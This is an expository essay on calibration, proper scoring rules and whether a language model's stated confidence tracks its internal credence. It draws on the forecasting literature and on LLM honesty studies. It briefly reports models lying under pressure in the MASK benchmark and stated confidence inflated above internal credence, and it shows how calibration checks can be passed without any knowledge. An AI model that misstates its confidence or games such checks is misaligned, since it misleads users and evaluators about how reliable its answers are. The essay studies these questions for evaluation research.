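# When calibrated confidence must track a language model's internal credence

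## Stated confidence, correctness and internal credence

Suppose a user asks a language model which city hosted the 1912 Summer Olympics, and the model replies "Stockholm, 70%". The 70% is the model's stated confidence, or report, which is the probability it gives, in words or numbers, that its answer is correct. Researchers code the outcome as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Stockholm did host those Games, so the outcome here is 1. The model also has an internal credence, which is the degree of confidence in the answer that is encoded in its internal state.

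The internal credence may differ from the stated 70%. The computation that produced "Stockholm" may have strongly favored it over every other city, with the model stating 70% for every question about sport. Or the computation may have been close to a toss-up between Stockholm and London. Researchers mostly grade stated confidence against outcomes, but a good grade doesn't show that the model is reporting its own uncertainty if it could have earned the same grade while ignoring that uncertainty. Whether it could have is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

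### Scoring a report

Calibration is the most familiar way to grade stated confidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) counts a model's predictions as calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often the outcomes occur. For stated confidence, this means that a fraction p of the answers given with confidence p are correct. If a model states 70% on 200 answers, 140 of them should be right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so the Stockholm answer alone can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. Every calibration check therefore needs a reference class, the set of questions over which the tester averages accuracy.

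Researchers usually summarize calibration in a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups with similar reports, take the gap between the average report and the accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups of equal size. A perfectly calibrated set of reports has an ECE of zero.

A scoring rule works on one answer at a time. It assigns a penalty to each pair of report and outcome, and the tester averages the penalties. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the condition that such a rule should meet. Let q be the probability that the answer is correct. The rule is proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than q itself, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. The standard case is the Brier loss, (p − y)², where p is the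 report and y the outcome. Its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the average penalty is lowest only when the report is q. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for a report of 0.7, 0.25 for a report of 0.9, and 0.30 for a claim of certainty.

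Some sensible-looking penalties reward dishonest reports. One is the absolute difference between report and outcome, |p − y|. When q is 0.7, its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1. A forecaster who faces that penalty therefore does best to claim certainty about something that fails three times in ten. Waghmare and Ziegel recount that Brier, in 1950, was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

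### Truthfulness and honesty

A statement can be true even if the speaker doesn't believe it. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) calls a system truthful if its statements match the world and honest if they match its beliefs. In a call for research proposals, Owain Evans gives the example of a system that believes the Earth is flat. The system is honest but not truthful if it says the Earth is flat, and truthful but not honest if, to do better on science quizzes, it says the Earth is round.

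The distinction between truthfulness and honesty also applies to probabilities. Reports of 70% are truthful, in a broad sense, if 70% of the answers given with them are right, while a report of 70% is honest if the model's internal credence is 0.7. A calibration score directly measures only truthfulness, because it is computed only from reports and outcomes. Two models with the same reports and outcomes get the same ECE and Brier loss, however much their internal states differ.

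A strictly proper rule does not ensure that honest reports get the best score, although Brier meant his to prevent forecasters from gaining by dishonesty. Which report is best depends on whether q is the forecaster's credence or the frequency of correct answers. A forecaster that tries to minimise its expected penalty can calculate that expectation only from its own beliefs, so its best report is its credence. But the penalties that the tester adds up depend on how often the answers are right. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of a batch of answers, of which 70% are correct. Honest reports of 0.9 have an average Brier loss of 0.25. Reports of 0.7 have a lower loss of 0.21, although they misstate the model's credence.

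In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a real forecasting model was right only 70% of the time when it stated a probability of 0.93, and only 44% of the time when it stated 0.75. When it stated 0.93, its internal credence may have been about that high, making it sincerely overconfident, or it may have been closer to 0.70, with the stated figure inflated. The calibration error is the same in both cases, so testers can't tell from it which explanation is right.

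Choosing between these accounts requires a measure of internal credence, and researchers usually rely on one of three proxies. The first is token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigns to the words, or pieces of words, in its answer. The second is agreement among repeated answers, which is the share of fresh attempts at the same question that end in the same answer. The third is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a quantity, such as the chance that the answer is correct, from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Researchers still disagree about which of these, if any, is the model's credence.

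In the forecasting study, a probe's estimates had an ECE of 0.044 over 3,020 forecasts, against 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. The study concludes that the model's words distort a well-calibrated internal confidence. That may be right, but the comparison is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because the two sets of numbers were about equally good at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. Their AUROCs were 0.756 and 0.758, where AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, and guessing scores 0.5. The probe's advantage was therefore in the level of its numbers, and a fixed rule for lowering the model's high stated probabilities might have produced much of it. The researchers had also trained the probe on correctness, so it could have learned the right level from the outcomes rather than from any confidence the model already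 had.

Direct tests of honesty compare a model's statements with a measure of its beliefs, rather than with outcomes as a calibration score does. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on plain factual statements. They gave a model a prompt with an incentive to assert something false, then established its belief by asking it neutrally and repeatedly, and counted a lie when its statement under pressure conflicted with that belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues complain that many tests presented as measures of honesty in fact measure accuracy. Much the same complaint applies to using a calibration score as evidence of honesty.

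The counterpart of such a test for confidence is called faithful calibration. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) formalised it using the gap between how decisively a model words an answer and how confident it is internally. The score for one statement is 1 − |D − C|, where D is the decisiveness of the wording and C is the internal confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula does not include whether the answer is correct. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) likewise distinguishes faithful calibration, which measures agreement with the model's own confidence, from traditional calibration, which measures agreement with externally judged correctness.

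The two standards also differ in practice. *MetaFaith* (2025) measured how several methods for aligning confidence with correctness affected faithfulness in four models. Two of the methods made faithfulness drastically worse. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, report a case in which wording, correctness and internal confidence all differ. QwQ-32B, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, got 11% of a set of very hard expert questions right. The wording of its reasoning averaged 0.55 for decisiveness. Its internal confidence averaged 0.61, 0.70 or 0.82, depending on whether the researchers estimated it from token probabilities, repeated sampling or hidden states.

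Developers tend to want both standards at once. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes both in its entry for "calibrated". Under that entry, a model's uncertainty should rest on evidence and sound reasoning, and the model should not convey more or less confidence than it has. A model with well-calibrated credences can meet both standards by stating them. For the model with a credence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 70%, no single number meets both, so the credence itself has to improve.

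### Two senses of tracking

A report can depend on a credence without being equal to it. For example, a model might report 0.95 whenever its credence is 0.9, and 0.7 whenever its credence is 0.5. A listener who knew this pattern could work out the credence from the report. The model's reports track its credence, which can mean two things. Statistical tracking means that the report varies with the internal credence across questions, whatever the cause. Causal tracking means that changing the internal credence, with the question held fixed, changes the report.

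Testing for statistical tracking requires only a set of questions and a stand-in for credence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) ran such a test on 30 models and ten tasks. The question-level association between stated and internal confidence was weak on average, though stronger on easier questions and in models with a stronger base. In models further trained to follow instructions, the association was sometimes stronger even though the gap between the two numbers was larger.

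Even a strong association between stated confidence and internal credence would not show what causes it. Stated confidence can rest on outside evidence, which is anything other than internal credence that bears on whether the answer is right, such as the topic, the wording of the question or the model's past accuracy. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, warn that a model may learn to hedge whenever a question mentions someone or something obscure. Its internal credence is also likely to be low on such questions, so the two would fall together even if neither affected the other. Kadavath and colleagues similarly worry that a classifier they trained to predict whether a model knows an answer might have learned only how hard questions are in general, and nothing specific to that model.

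Testing for causal tracking requires an intervention. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), researchers used activation steering, adding a pattern associated with high or low confidence to the model's activations. Adding it at a position just after the answer raised or lowered stated confidence to match, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. Adding it at the first token of the answer had no such effect. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method using concepts instead of confidence. Models sometimes noticed and correctly named the added concept, but this ability was highly unreliable.

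Some philosophical accounts of introspection require the causal link. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a self-report counts as introspection only if a causal chain leads from the internal state to the content of the report. On that view, the model that hedges about obscure people is not introspecting, however closely its hedges match its credence.

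Causal tracking can also occur with hardly any statistical tracking. Suppose a model reports 90% unless its credence drops below 0.3, which never happens on ordinary questions. The model would report 90% on all of those questions, but steering could push its credence below 0.3 and change the report. There are doubts about how sharp the distinction is and what steering alters, but the definitions are clear enough to work with.

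### A thousand questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. On 500 of them its internal credence is 0.9, and it gets 450 right. On the other 500 its internal credence is 0.5, and it gets 250 right. Its credences are therefore exactly calibrated, which is a generous assumption. This model can be both honest and truthful just by stating its credence, so if another way of reporting scores equally well, a faulty credence is not the explanation.

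Suppose a tester now has only the reports and the outcomes. The model might state 0.9 on the first 500 questions and 0.5 on the rest. It might state the same number on all 1,000. Or it might state one number for history questions and another for chemistry questions, regardless of its credence. Which of these reports would pass a calibration check, and would the Brier loss rank them differently?

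## What calibration and refinement each require

All three ways of reporting can pass a calibration check. Reports of 0.9 and 0.5 pass because the model's credences are calibrated. A report of 0.7 on every question also passes, with an ECE of zero, because 700 of the 1,000 answers are right. That report depends only on the model's overall accuracy, not on its credence in any particular answer.

Reports based only on topic can also be calibrated. Suppose half of the questions are about history and half about chemistry, 400 of the 500 high-credence answers are about history, and answers with the same credence are equally accurate in both subjects. The model then gets 410 history questions and 290 chemistry questions right, so it is calibrated if it reports 0.82 for every history answer and 0.58 for every chemistry answer.

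*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) publishes other measures alongside ECE because a constant report, in which a model predicts its average accuracy for every example, can look well calibrated without showing which answers are wrong.

The check rules out reporting 0.8 on every question, as well as reporting 1.0 and 0.4 in place of 0.9 and 0.5. The reports that pass can be characterized exactly.

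### Which reports calibration allows

In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) study an expert who knows the true probability of an event each day and has a stake in what a listener does. The listener knows nothing about the process that generates the events, and acts on a forecast only if the expert's past forecasts are calibrated. Jain and Perchet prove that the expert can keep passing this test with a given distribution of forecasts if and only if that distribution is a mean-preserving contraction of the distribution of truthful forecasts.

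A mean-preserving contraction pools cases and gives each pool its average. Let the truthful forecasts be p₁, p₂ and so on, and let λᵢ be the share of days on which the truth is pᵢ. The expert assigns a fraction Gᵢⱼ of the days at pᵢ to the announced forecast fⱼ. That forecast then covers a share νⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢGᵢⱼ of all days, and its value has to satisfy

νⱼfⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢGᵢⱼpᵢ.

fⱼ is the average of the true probabilities that the expert has pooled under it. Pooling is a contraction because it draws the forecasts together, and it leaves their overall average unchanged.

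Calibration leads to this condition because the event must happen with frequency f on the days with forecast f. In the long run, its frequency on those days equals the average of their true probabilities, so f must equal that average. Conversely, an expert can produce a given contraction by looking at the true probability each day and drawing the forecast at random with the probabilities in G. The proof assumes that the process is stationary and ergodic, which means roughly that its statistics don't drift and that one long record is enough to reveal them. Questions drawn independently from a fixed pool satisfy this assumption.

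Jain and Perchet illustrate the result with ten days of weather. Each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before, so the truthful forecast for rain is 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Truthful | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
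| Coarse | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Extreme | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The truthful forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain on five days, with rain on four, and 20% on the other five, with rain on one. The coarse forecaster announces 60% on five days, with rain on three, and 40% on the other five, with rain on two. Both forecasters' percentages exactly match how often it rained. The extreme forecaster is off by 20 points on each of its two forecasts, so it fails at Jain and Perchet's tolerance of 0.1.

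Ten days is a short record, and the coarse forecaster is a little lucky. Four of its 60% days had a true probability of 80% and one had 20%, so with that mix it would rain 68% of the time in the long run. To stay calibrated over a long record, the coarse forecaster would need two days at 80% for every one at 20%. No mix of these days would make the extreme forecaster calibrated, because an average never lies outside the range of the numbers averaged.

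In the thousand questions, the model's credence takes the place of the true probability. The constant report pools all the answers. The topic reports divide them into two pools, one with four high-credence answers for every low-credence answer and the other with the reverse ratio. The model could also choose its reports by flipping a biased coin. When its credence is 0.9, it reports 0.8 three times in four and 0.6 otherwise. When its credence is 0.5, it reports 0.6 three times in four and 0.8 otherwise. On average, 375 high-credence and 125 low-credence answers then get a report of 0.8, and 400 of those 500 are right. This is calibrated garbling, because the reports are less informative than the credence but each matches the accuracy of the answers given that report.

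Under the pooling condition, a calibrated report that varies must also statistically track the credence, unless it draws on evidence that the credence lacks. Suppose that once the credence is known, the report adds nothing about whether the answer is right. Then the average credence behind each calibrated report equals the report, so the covariance of report and credence equals the variance of the report. Their correlation is therefore the standard deviation of the reports divided by that of the credences, which is 0.5 for the coin and 0.6 for the topic reports. The constant report has a standard deviation of zero and tracks nothing. A calibrated report that varies need not track the credence causally, however. If someone changed the model's credence in a history answer, a report based on topic would still be 0.82.

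A garbled forecast can be badly misleading on a given day even when the forecaster's record is perfectly calibrated. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that knows the chance of a good market is either 5% or 95%. Precise forecasts help its reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site for longer. With suitable weights on these two aims, its best calibrated strategy is to announce 15% and 85% instead. When the platform knows the chance is 5%, it announces 15% eight times in nine and 85% the other time.

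### Calibration without knowledge

The constant report of 0.7 requires the model to know how accurate it is, but calibration is possible without that knowledge. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature and proves that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can become calibrated in the long run, whatever the outcomes, if it randomizes its forecasts.

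The random draw is essential. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) shows that a forecaster without one cannot stay calibrated if it rains whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. If the forecaster draws the forecast at random, the weather can depend on the odds of the draw but not on its result, so it can no longer be chosen to contradict every forecast.

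Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, writes up a short proof he first gave in 1995. In the proof, a rainmaker chooses the weather each day by some strategy, which may be random. If the forecaster knew the strategy, they could simply calculate the probability of rain and announce it, rounded to one of N evenly spaced values. Rounding introduces an error of at most 1/(2N), and chance fluctuations add at most another 1/(2N) on average once N³ days have passed. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to each strategy the rainmaker might adopt.

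But the forecaster needs one strategy that works against all of them. Having a good reply to each opposing strategy doesn't generally guarantee this (Hart's analogy is that everyone has a mother, but nobody is the mother of everyone). It does here if the number of days and the list of possible forecasts are fixed, because each player then has finitely many strategies. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player in such a game who has a good reply to every opposing strategy also has a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of them. According to Hart, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper on the ground that the result could not be true, and it was published seven years after their technical report.

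Hart bounds an ECE with one group for each allowed report. With N = 10, the bound covers exactly 1,000 questions, and a procedure without any information about those questions can guarantee an expected ECE of at most 0.1.

The minimax proof shows that such a procedure exists but doesn't supply one. Foster and Hart's 2021 paper gives a simple one. For each allowed report, the forecaster keeps a running gap, which is the number of answers given that report that were right minus the number expected to be right if the report were accurate. If 50 answers were given a report of 0.6 and 32 were right, the gap at 0.6 is +2. If another 50 were given 0.7 and 34 were right, the gap at 0.7 is −1. Whenever some report has a gap of zero, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise it finds two neighbouring reports, the lower with a positive gap and the higher with a negative one, and picks one at random, with probabilities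 inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps. Here it would report 0.6 with probability 1/3 and 0.7 with probability 2/3. The expected effect on the sum of the squared gaps is then small and, to a first approximation, the same whether the next answer is right or wrong.

This procedure does not refer to the question, the answer or the forecaster's state of mind. Foster and Hart call "forecasting" a misnomer for it and suggest "backcasting", since it only keeps the past record in order.

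The procedure needs each outcome before it makes the next report, and a language model taking a test normally doesn't get that feedback. On the thousand questions in random order, the procedure would also do no better than a constant report. It has no information about which question comes next, so the answers that receive any frequently used report will be right about 70% of the time, and its reports have to settle near 0.7 to be calibrated.

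The theorem matters more for the tester. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, call a test manipulable if someone ignorant of the process can almost surely pass it by choosing forecasts at random in a suitable way. They imagine a tester who offers a reward to anyone claiming to know the process and imposes a larger penalty on anyone who then fails. If the test is calibration, ignorant people will still accept the offer, because they can be nearly certain of passing. The same is true of every test that uses only the forecasts made and the events that followed. Olszewski and Sandroni do construct a nonmanipulable test, but it requires the expert to supply a complete theory in advance, including forecasts for what would follow events that never happen.

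These results concern only whether a forecaster passes or fails a test. They don't imply that an ignorant forecaster can match an informed one's Brier loss, and in general it can't.

### Splitting the Brier loss

Take all the answers that carry a report p, and let a be the fraction of them that are right. The formula for the expected Brier loss applies within this group, with a in place of q, so the average loss there is (p − a)² + a(1 − a). Averaging over the groups, each weighted by its share of the answers, gives

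Brier loss = average of (p − a)² + average of a(1 − a).

The first part, the calibration term, is zero if every report matches the accuracy of its group. The second, the refinement term, is low when the answers in each group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, trace this split to work by Sanders in 1963 and Murphy in 1972. They describe a forecaster as someone who sorts days into bins and then labels each bin, so that the calibration term measures the labels and the refinement term measures the sorting.

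The calibration term and ECE are zero for the constant report of 0.7 and for a model that reports its credence. The refinement term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the constant report. For the model that reports its credence, it is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17. That model's Brier loss is therefore lower by 0.04.

That 0.04 is the variance of the credence. Write ā for the overall accuracy. Because the average of a² is ā² plus the variance of a, the refinement term can be rewritten:

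average of a(1 − a) = ā(1 − ā) − variance of a.

Forecasters call ā(1 − ā) the uncertainty and the variance of a the resolution. The uncertainty depends on the share of answers that are right, not on the reports. Here it is 0.21, which is the loss from always reporting the overall accuracy. When the model reports its credence, a takes the values 0.9 and 0.5, each 0.2 away from the mean, so the resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. If the model's credence hardly varied, reporting it would barely reduce the loss compared with always reporting the overall accuracy. With credences of 0.72 and 0.68, the reduction would be 0.0004.

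The reports considered so far compare as follows, along with one more, in which the model moves its credence halfway towards 0.7.

| Report | ECE | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on every question | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 0.8 or 0.6, by biased coin | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.82 for history, 0.58 for chemistry | 0 | 0 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| Credence, 0.9 or 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
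| Credence moved halfway, 0.8 or 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.170 | 0.180 |

The last row and the coin row use the same two numbers equally often. The coin row's reports are perfectly calibrated, while the last row's are too cautious by 0.1 on every answer. The last row still has the lower loss, because its report of 0.8 always corresponds to a credence of 0.9. A tester who chose between the two by ECE would therefore pick the one with the higher loss.

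The same thing happens in Jain and Perchet's ten-day example. The truthful forecasts have a Brier loss of 0.16 and the coarse ones 0.24. The extreme forecasts, which failed the calibration check, have a loss of 0.20. They sort the days the same way the truthful ones do, so their refinement term is also 0.16, and their wrong labels add only 0.04 to the loss. Foster and Hart conclude from cases like this that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

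Swapping the numbers a model reports doesn't change the refinement term, even if lower reports then correspond to higher credences. A model that reported 0.5 at a credence of 0.9 and 0.9 at a credence of 0.5 would keep a refinement term of 0.17, but its calibration term would rise to 0.16 and its AUROC would fall from 0.74 to 0.26. A low refinement term therefore means that the reports carry information about which answers are right, but not that a user can take them at face value.

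None of this depends on squaring the error. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, prove a similar split for every strictly proper score on yes/no events, and Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extends it to events with any finite number of outcomes. Let s(p, q) be the expected penalty for a report p when the true probability is q. Let e(q) = s(q, q) be the penalty that remains when the report is right, and d(p, q) = s(p, q) − s(q, q) the extra penalty when it is not. The expected score is then

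e(ā) − average of d(ā, a) + average of d(p, a),

which is uncertainty, minus resolution, plus calibration error. With the logarithmic score, where the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, the constant report has a loss of 0.611 and the credence report 0.509.

A tester also cannot learn more from the calibration term by switching to another bounded proper score. Foster and Hart prove in *Proper Calibeating* (2026) that if the calibration term vanishes under the Brier score, it vanishes under every bounded proper score. So a procedure that achieves calibration without knowing the process that generates the outcomes achieves it under all of those scores.

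### When one forecaster is better on every score

In the thousand questions, anyone who sees the credence reports can produce the garbled ones by announcing 0.7 every time or by tossing the biased coin, but nobody can recover the credences from a string of 0.7s. DeGroot and Fienberg use this asymmetry to define refinement. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if applying a fixed random rule to each of the first one's forecasts could produce calibrated forecasts with the same distribution as the second's. The least refined calibrated forecaster always gives the overall frequency, and the most refined announces only 0 or 1 and is never wrong.

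For calibrated forecasters, this coincides with sufficiency, an older idea from the theory of experiments that also applies to forecasters who are not calibrated. Bröcker shows that if one forecaster is sufficient for another, its resolution is at least as high under every strictly proper score. He also shows that replacing each forecast with the frequency of the event when that forecast is made gives a strictly lower expected loss than any other report computed from the forecast, with or without a random draw.

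For a language model, this gives a first condition under which a good score requires the report to depend on credence. Suppose the model has only its credence to go on and the tester uses a strictly proper score. Then the best report at each level of credence is the accuracy of the model's answers at that level. This equals the credence if the credence is calibrated, and is lower if the model is overconfident. For the best score, reports need to differ between two levels of credence only if accuracy differs between them. If credences of 0.6 and 0.8 both go with an accuracy of 70%, for example, reporting 0.7 for both does not worsen the score.

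Many pairs of forecasters can't be ordered this way. Suppose a second model answers the same thousand questions, is certain of 300 answers, all of them right, and has a credence of 4/7 (about 0.57) in the other 700, of which 400 are right. Both models are perfectly calibrated and both get 700 right. Neither model's credences can be obtained by averaging the other's, since no average of 0.9 and 0.5 is 1, and no average of 1 and 0.57 is 0.5. The first model has a slightly lower Brier loss (0.170 against 0.171), but the second has a clearly lower logarithmic loss (0.478 against 0.509). In their 2026 paper, Foster and Hart construct a similar disagreement between the Brier score and the spherical score, which is also proper. Which of two forecasters is better refined therefore depends on the score unless one is sufficient for the other.

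Masnadi-Shirazi (2013), in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*, argues that refinement has nothing to do with the quality of the forecaster. Two forecasters who see the same air-pressure readings should reach the same probability of rain, so one can be more refined only by having different data. The argument assumes what he calls responsiveness, which requires that different data always lead to different forecasts. Garbling violates this requirement. A model that reports 0.7 throughout may have the same evidence as one that reports 0.9 and 0.5, but leave that evidence out of its reports. The argument therefore shows only that the evidence limits how refined a calibrated report can be, and the forecaster still determines how close the report comes to that limit.

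More evidence raises the limit. Finlay and colleagues distinguish a model's confidence before it starts to reason about a problem from its confidence afterwards. The earlier confidence concerns its chance of solving problems like this one when it tries, and the later confidence concerns the particular answer it has reached. The ideal earlier confidence is the average of the ideal later confidences over all the answers the model might have produced, so it is a mean-preserving contraction of them. Both could have an ECE of zero, but the later confidence would have the lower refinement term whenever some attempts look better than others.

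### Repairing calibration from outside

Because the calibration term concerns only labels, someone who knows nothing about the forecaster can remove it from a finished record by replacing each report with the accuracy of the answers that carried it. This leaves the sorting and the refinement term unchanged, so the Brier loss falls by exactly the calibration term. For the model that moved its credence halfway towards 0.7, this changes 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.5, which reduces the loss from 0.18 to 0.17.

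In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart show how to do this as the answers come in, without knowing the final accuracies. Calibeating means beating another forecaster's Brier score by the amount of that forecaster's calibration term. Their method replaces each report with the accuracy of the earlier answers that carried the same report. If a model reports 0.8, and nine in ten of its previous answers at 0.8 were right, the corrected report is 0.9. After t answers with B different reports in use, the Brier score of the corrected reports exceeds the original refinement term by at most B(ln t + 1)/t. This bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an adversary.

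For two reports and 1,000 questions, that excess is at most 0.016. For eleven reports, such as 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, it could be as much as 0.087, which is larger than many calibration errors worth repairing. So the guarantee is useful only with few distinct reports or a long record. The corrected reports may also be miscalibrated. Foster and Hart give a second procedure, which uses random draws to produce forecasts that are calibrated and keep the expertise in the old ones.

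The original forecasts don't have to be numbers. A forecaster could call days "red" or "nice", and the method would attach a frequency to each word. A lookup table applied to a model's output can likewise lower its ECE without changing the model, so a fall in ECE doesn't by itself show that the model has become better at reporting its uncertainty. Relabelling can't improve the refinement term, because two groups of answers that received the same report can't be distinguished using the report alone.

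### An audit of three confidence signals

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg measured calibration and resolution separately in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026). They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three sets of factual recall questions and three sets of mathematics questions. For each of the 30 combinations of model and question set, they used 500 questions and kept 100 of those for the final test.

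They compared three signals. For verbal confidence, the model picked one of five labels, from CERTAIN to NO_IDEA. For agreement, they sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much the answers agreed. The third signal was a probe on the model's activations before it began to answer. They trained the probe to predict whether the ten answers would disagree, not whether the answer would be correct. All three signals were available for 842 test questions, and the models got 28% of these right.

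| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Verbal confidence ranks best on ECE and agreement ranks worst, but the order reverses on Brier loss. Agreement has the larger calibration error, perhaps because ten samples allow only a coarse score, but it has twice the resolution of verbal confidence, which more than offsets that error. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low ECE of verbal confidence to reports that cluster near the overall accuracy. Verbal confidence never exceeded 0.5 in nine of the ten combinations that supplied the 842 questions.

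This is close to the constant report. A constant report of 28% on these questions would have a Brier loss of 0.202, so the verbal labels carried some information. They removed about 16% of the uncertainty, compared with about 31% for agreement, which takes roughly ten times as much computation.

The ECE of 0.037 describes probabilities that the researchers assigned to the models' labels, not numbers the models produced. The researchers first assigned each label the accuracy of the answers that carried it, which is circular because it makes the labels calibrated by construction. They then switched to a fixed mapping from labels to probabilities and calibrated the results separately for each combination of model and question set. When they asked the same models for a number from 0 to 100 instead, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. Without adjustment, those numbers would have greatly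 overstated the models' accuracy.

Calibrating each combination of model and question set separately may also have inflated the resolution. Some question sets are much easier than others, so a report that only gave the average accuracy for its model and question set would show some resolution once the researchers pooled the results. Part of the 0.032 could come from these differences in average accuracy, just as the topic reports did better than the constant one. The same applies to the other two signals, so we can't tell from the audit how much of any signal's resolution comes from distinguishing between questions within a set.

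The ranking by ECE is the less secure of the two. Before the study, Ghosh and colleagues predicted that agreement would be the best calibrated signal and verbal confidence the worst. On all the test questions available for each signal, the three ECEs were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, and the interval for the difference between best and worst included zero. The matched comparison uses only a third of the combinations, all from one family of small models, and the automatic grader marked some correct mathematics answers as wrong. The study also had 500 questions per combination instead of the planned 2,000.

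## When a policy that ignores internal credence scores equally well

On the thousand questions, reporting confidence by topic closed part of the gap in Brier loss between the constant report and the credence report. Topic is only one kind of outside evidence, and with good enough outside evidence, a model could match the credence report's loss of 0.170 without using its credence.

### The condition and its proof

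For a randomly chosen question, let Y be the outcome, C the model's internal credence and S the outside evidence. A reporting policy is a rule that turns its inputs into a report. E[Y | S, C] is the fraction of right answers among those with given values of S and C, and E[Y | S] is the fraction among those with a given value of S, regardless of C.

Under a strictly proper score, the best report is E[Y | S, C]. A policy that sees only S can tie with it if and only if

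E[Y | S, C] = E[Y | S]

almost surely, which means for every combination of evidence and credence that actually occurs.

To prove this, write q for E[Y | S, C] and consider all the answers with one particular combination of S and C. A fraction q of them are right, so a report r has an expected penalty of e(q) + d(r, q), where, as before, e(q) is the unavoidable part and d(r, q) the extra penalty for a wrong report. Averaging over all combinations gives

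expected score = average of e(q) + average of d(r, q).

The first term doesn't depend on the reports. The second is never negative and, because the score is strictly proper, it is zero only if r equals q for every combination. So q is the best report, and any policy that ties with it must also report q. But when S is fixed, a policy that uses only S gives the same report at every level of credence. It can report q only if q doesn't vary with credence when S is fixed, and then q equals its average at that value of S, which is E[Y | S]. Conversely, if q equals E[Y | S], the policy can tie by reporting E[Y | S]. Randomizing the reports doesn't help, because every report would still have to equal q.

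Since Y is either 1 or 0, the condition means that the outcome and the credence are conditionally independent given the outside evidence. Once you know the evidence, also knowing the credence doesn't help you predict whether the answer is right. The credence may still be informative on its own and may be closely correlated with the evidence.

Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting*, prove a more general theorem. They call everything a forecaster can condition on the forecaster's information set, and they call a forecast ideal if it uses that set correctly. If one information set contains another, the ideal forecast from the larger set never has a worse expected score under a strictly proper rule. The two expected scores are equal exactly when the outcome is conditionally independent of the extra information, given the smaller set. The condition above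 is the special case in which the smaller set is S and the larger set adds C. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, state the result for variables with finitely many values, which is enough for the thousand questions. They use it to design payments that reward crowd workers for knowing more.

The theorem compares ideal forecasts, but real forecasts are hardly ever ideal, as Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) note in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*. A model that uses its internal credence badly can score worse than one that ignores it. Whether training brings a model's reports close to the ideal is a separate, empirical question.

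### The cost of ignoring credence

For the Brier loss, d(r, q) is (r − q)². Write b for E[Y | S]. Because q averages to b at each value of S, the cross term vanishes when the square is expanded around b:

average of (r − q)² = average of (r − b)² + average of (b − q)².

The best that a policy restricted to S can do is to report b, which removes the first term. Its loss then exceeds the best possible loss by

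average of (E[Y | S, C] − E[Y | S])².

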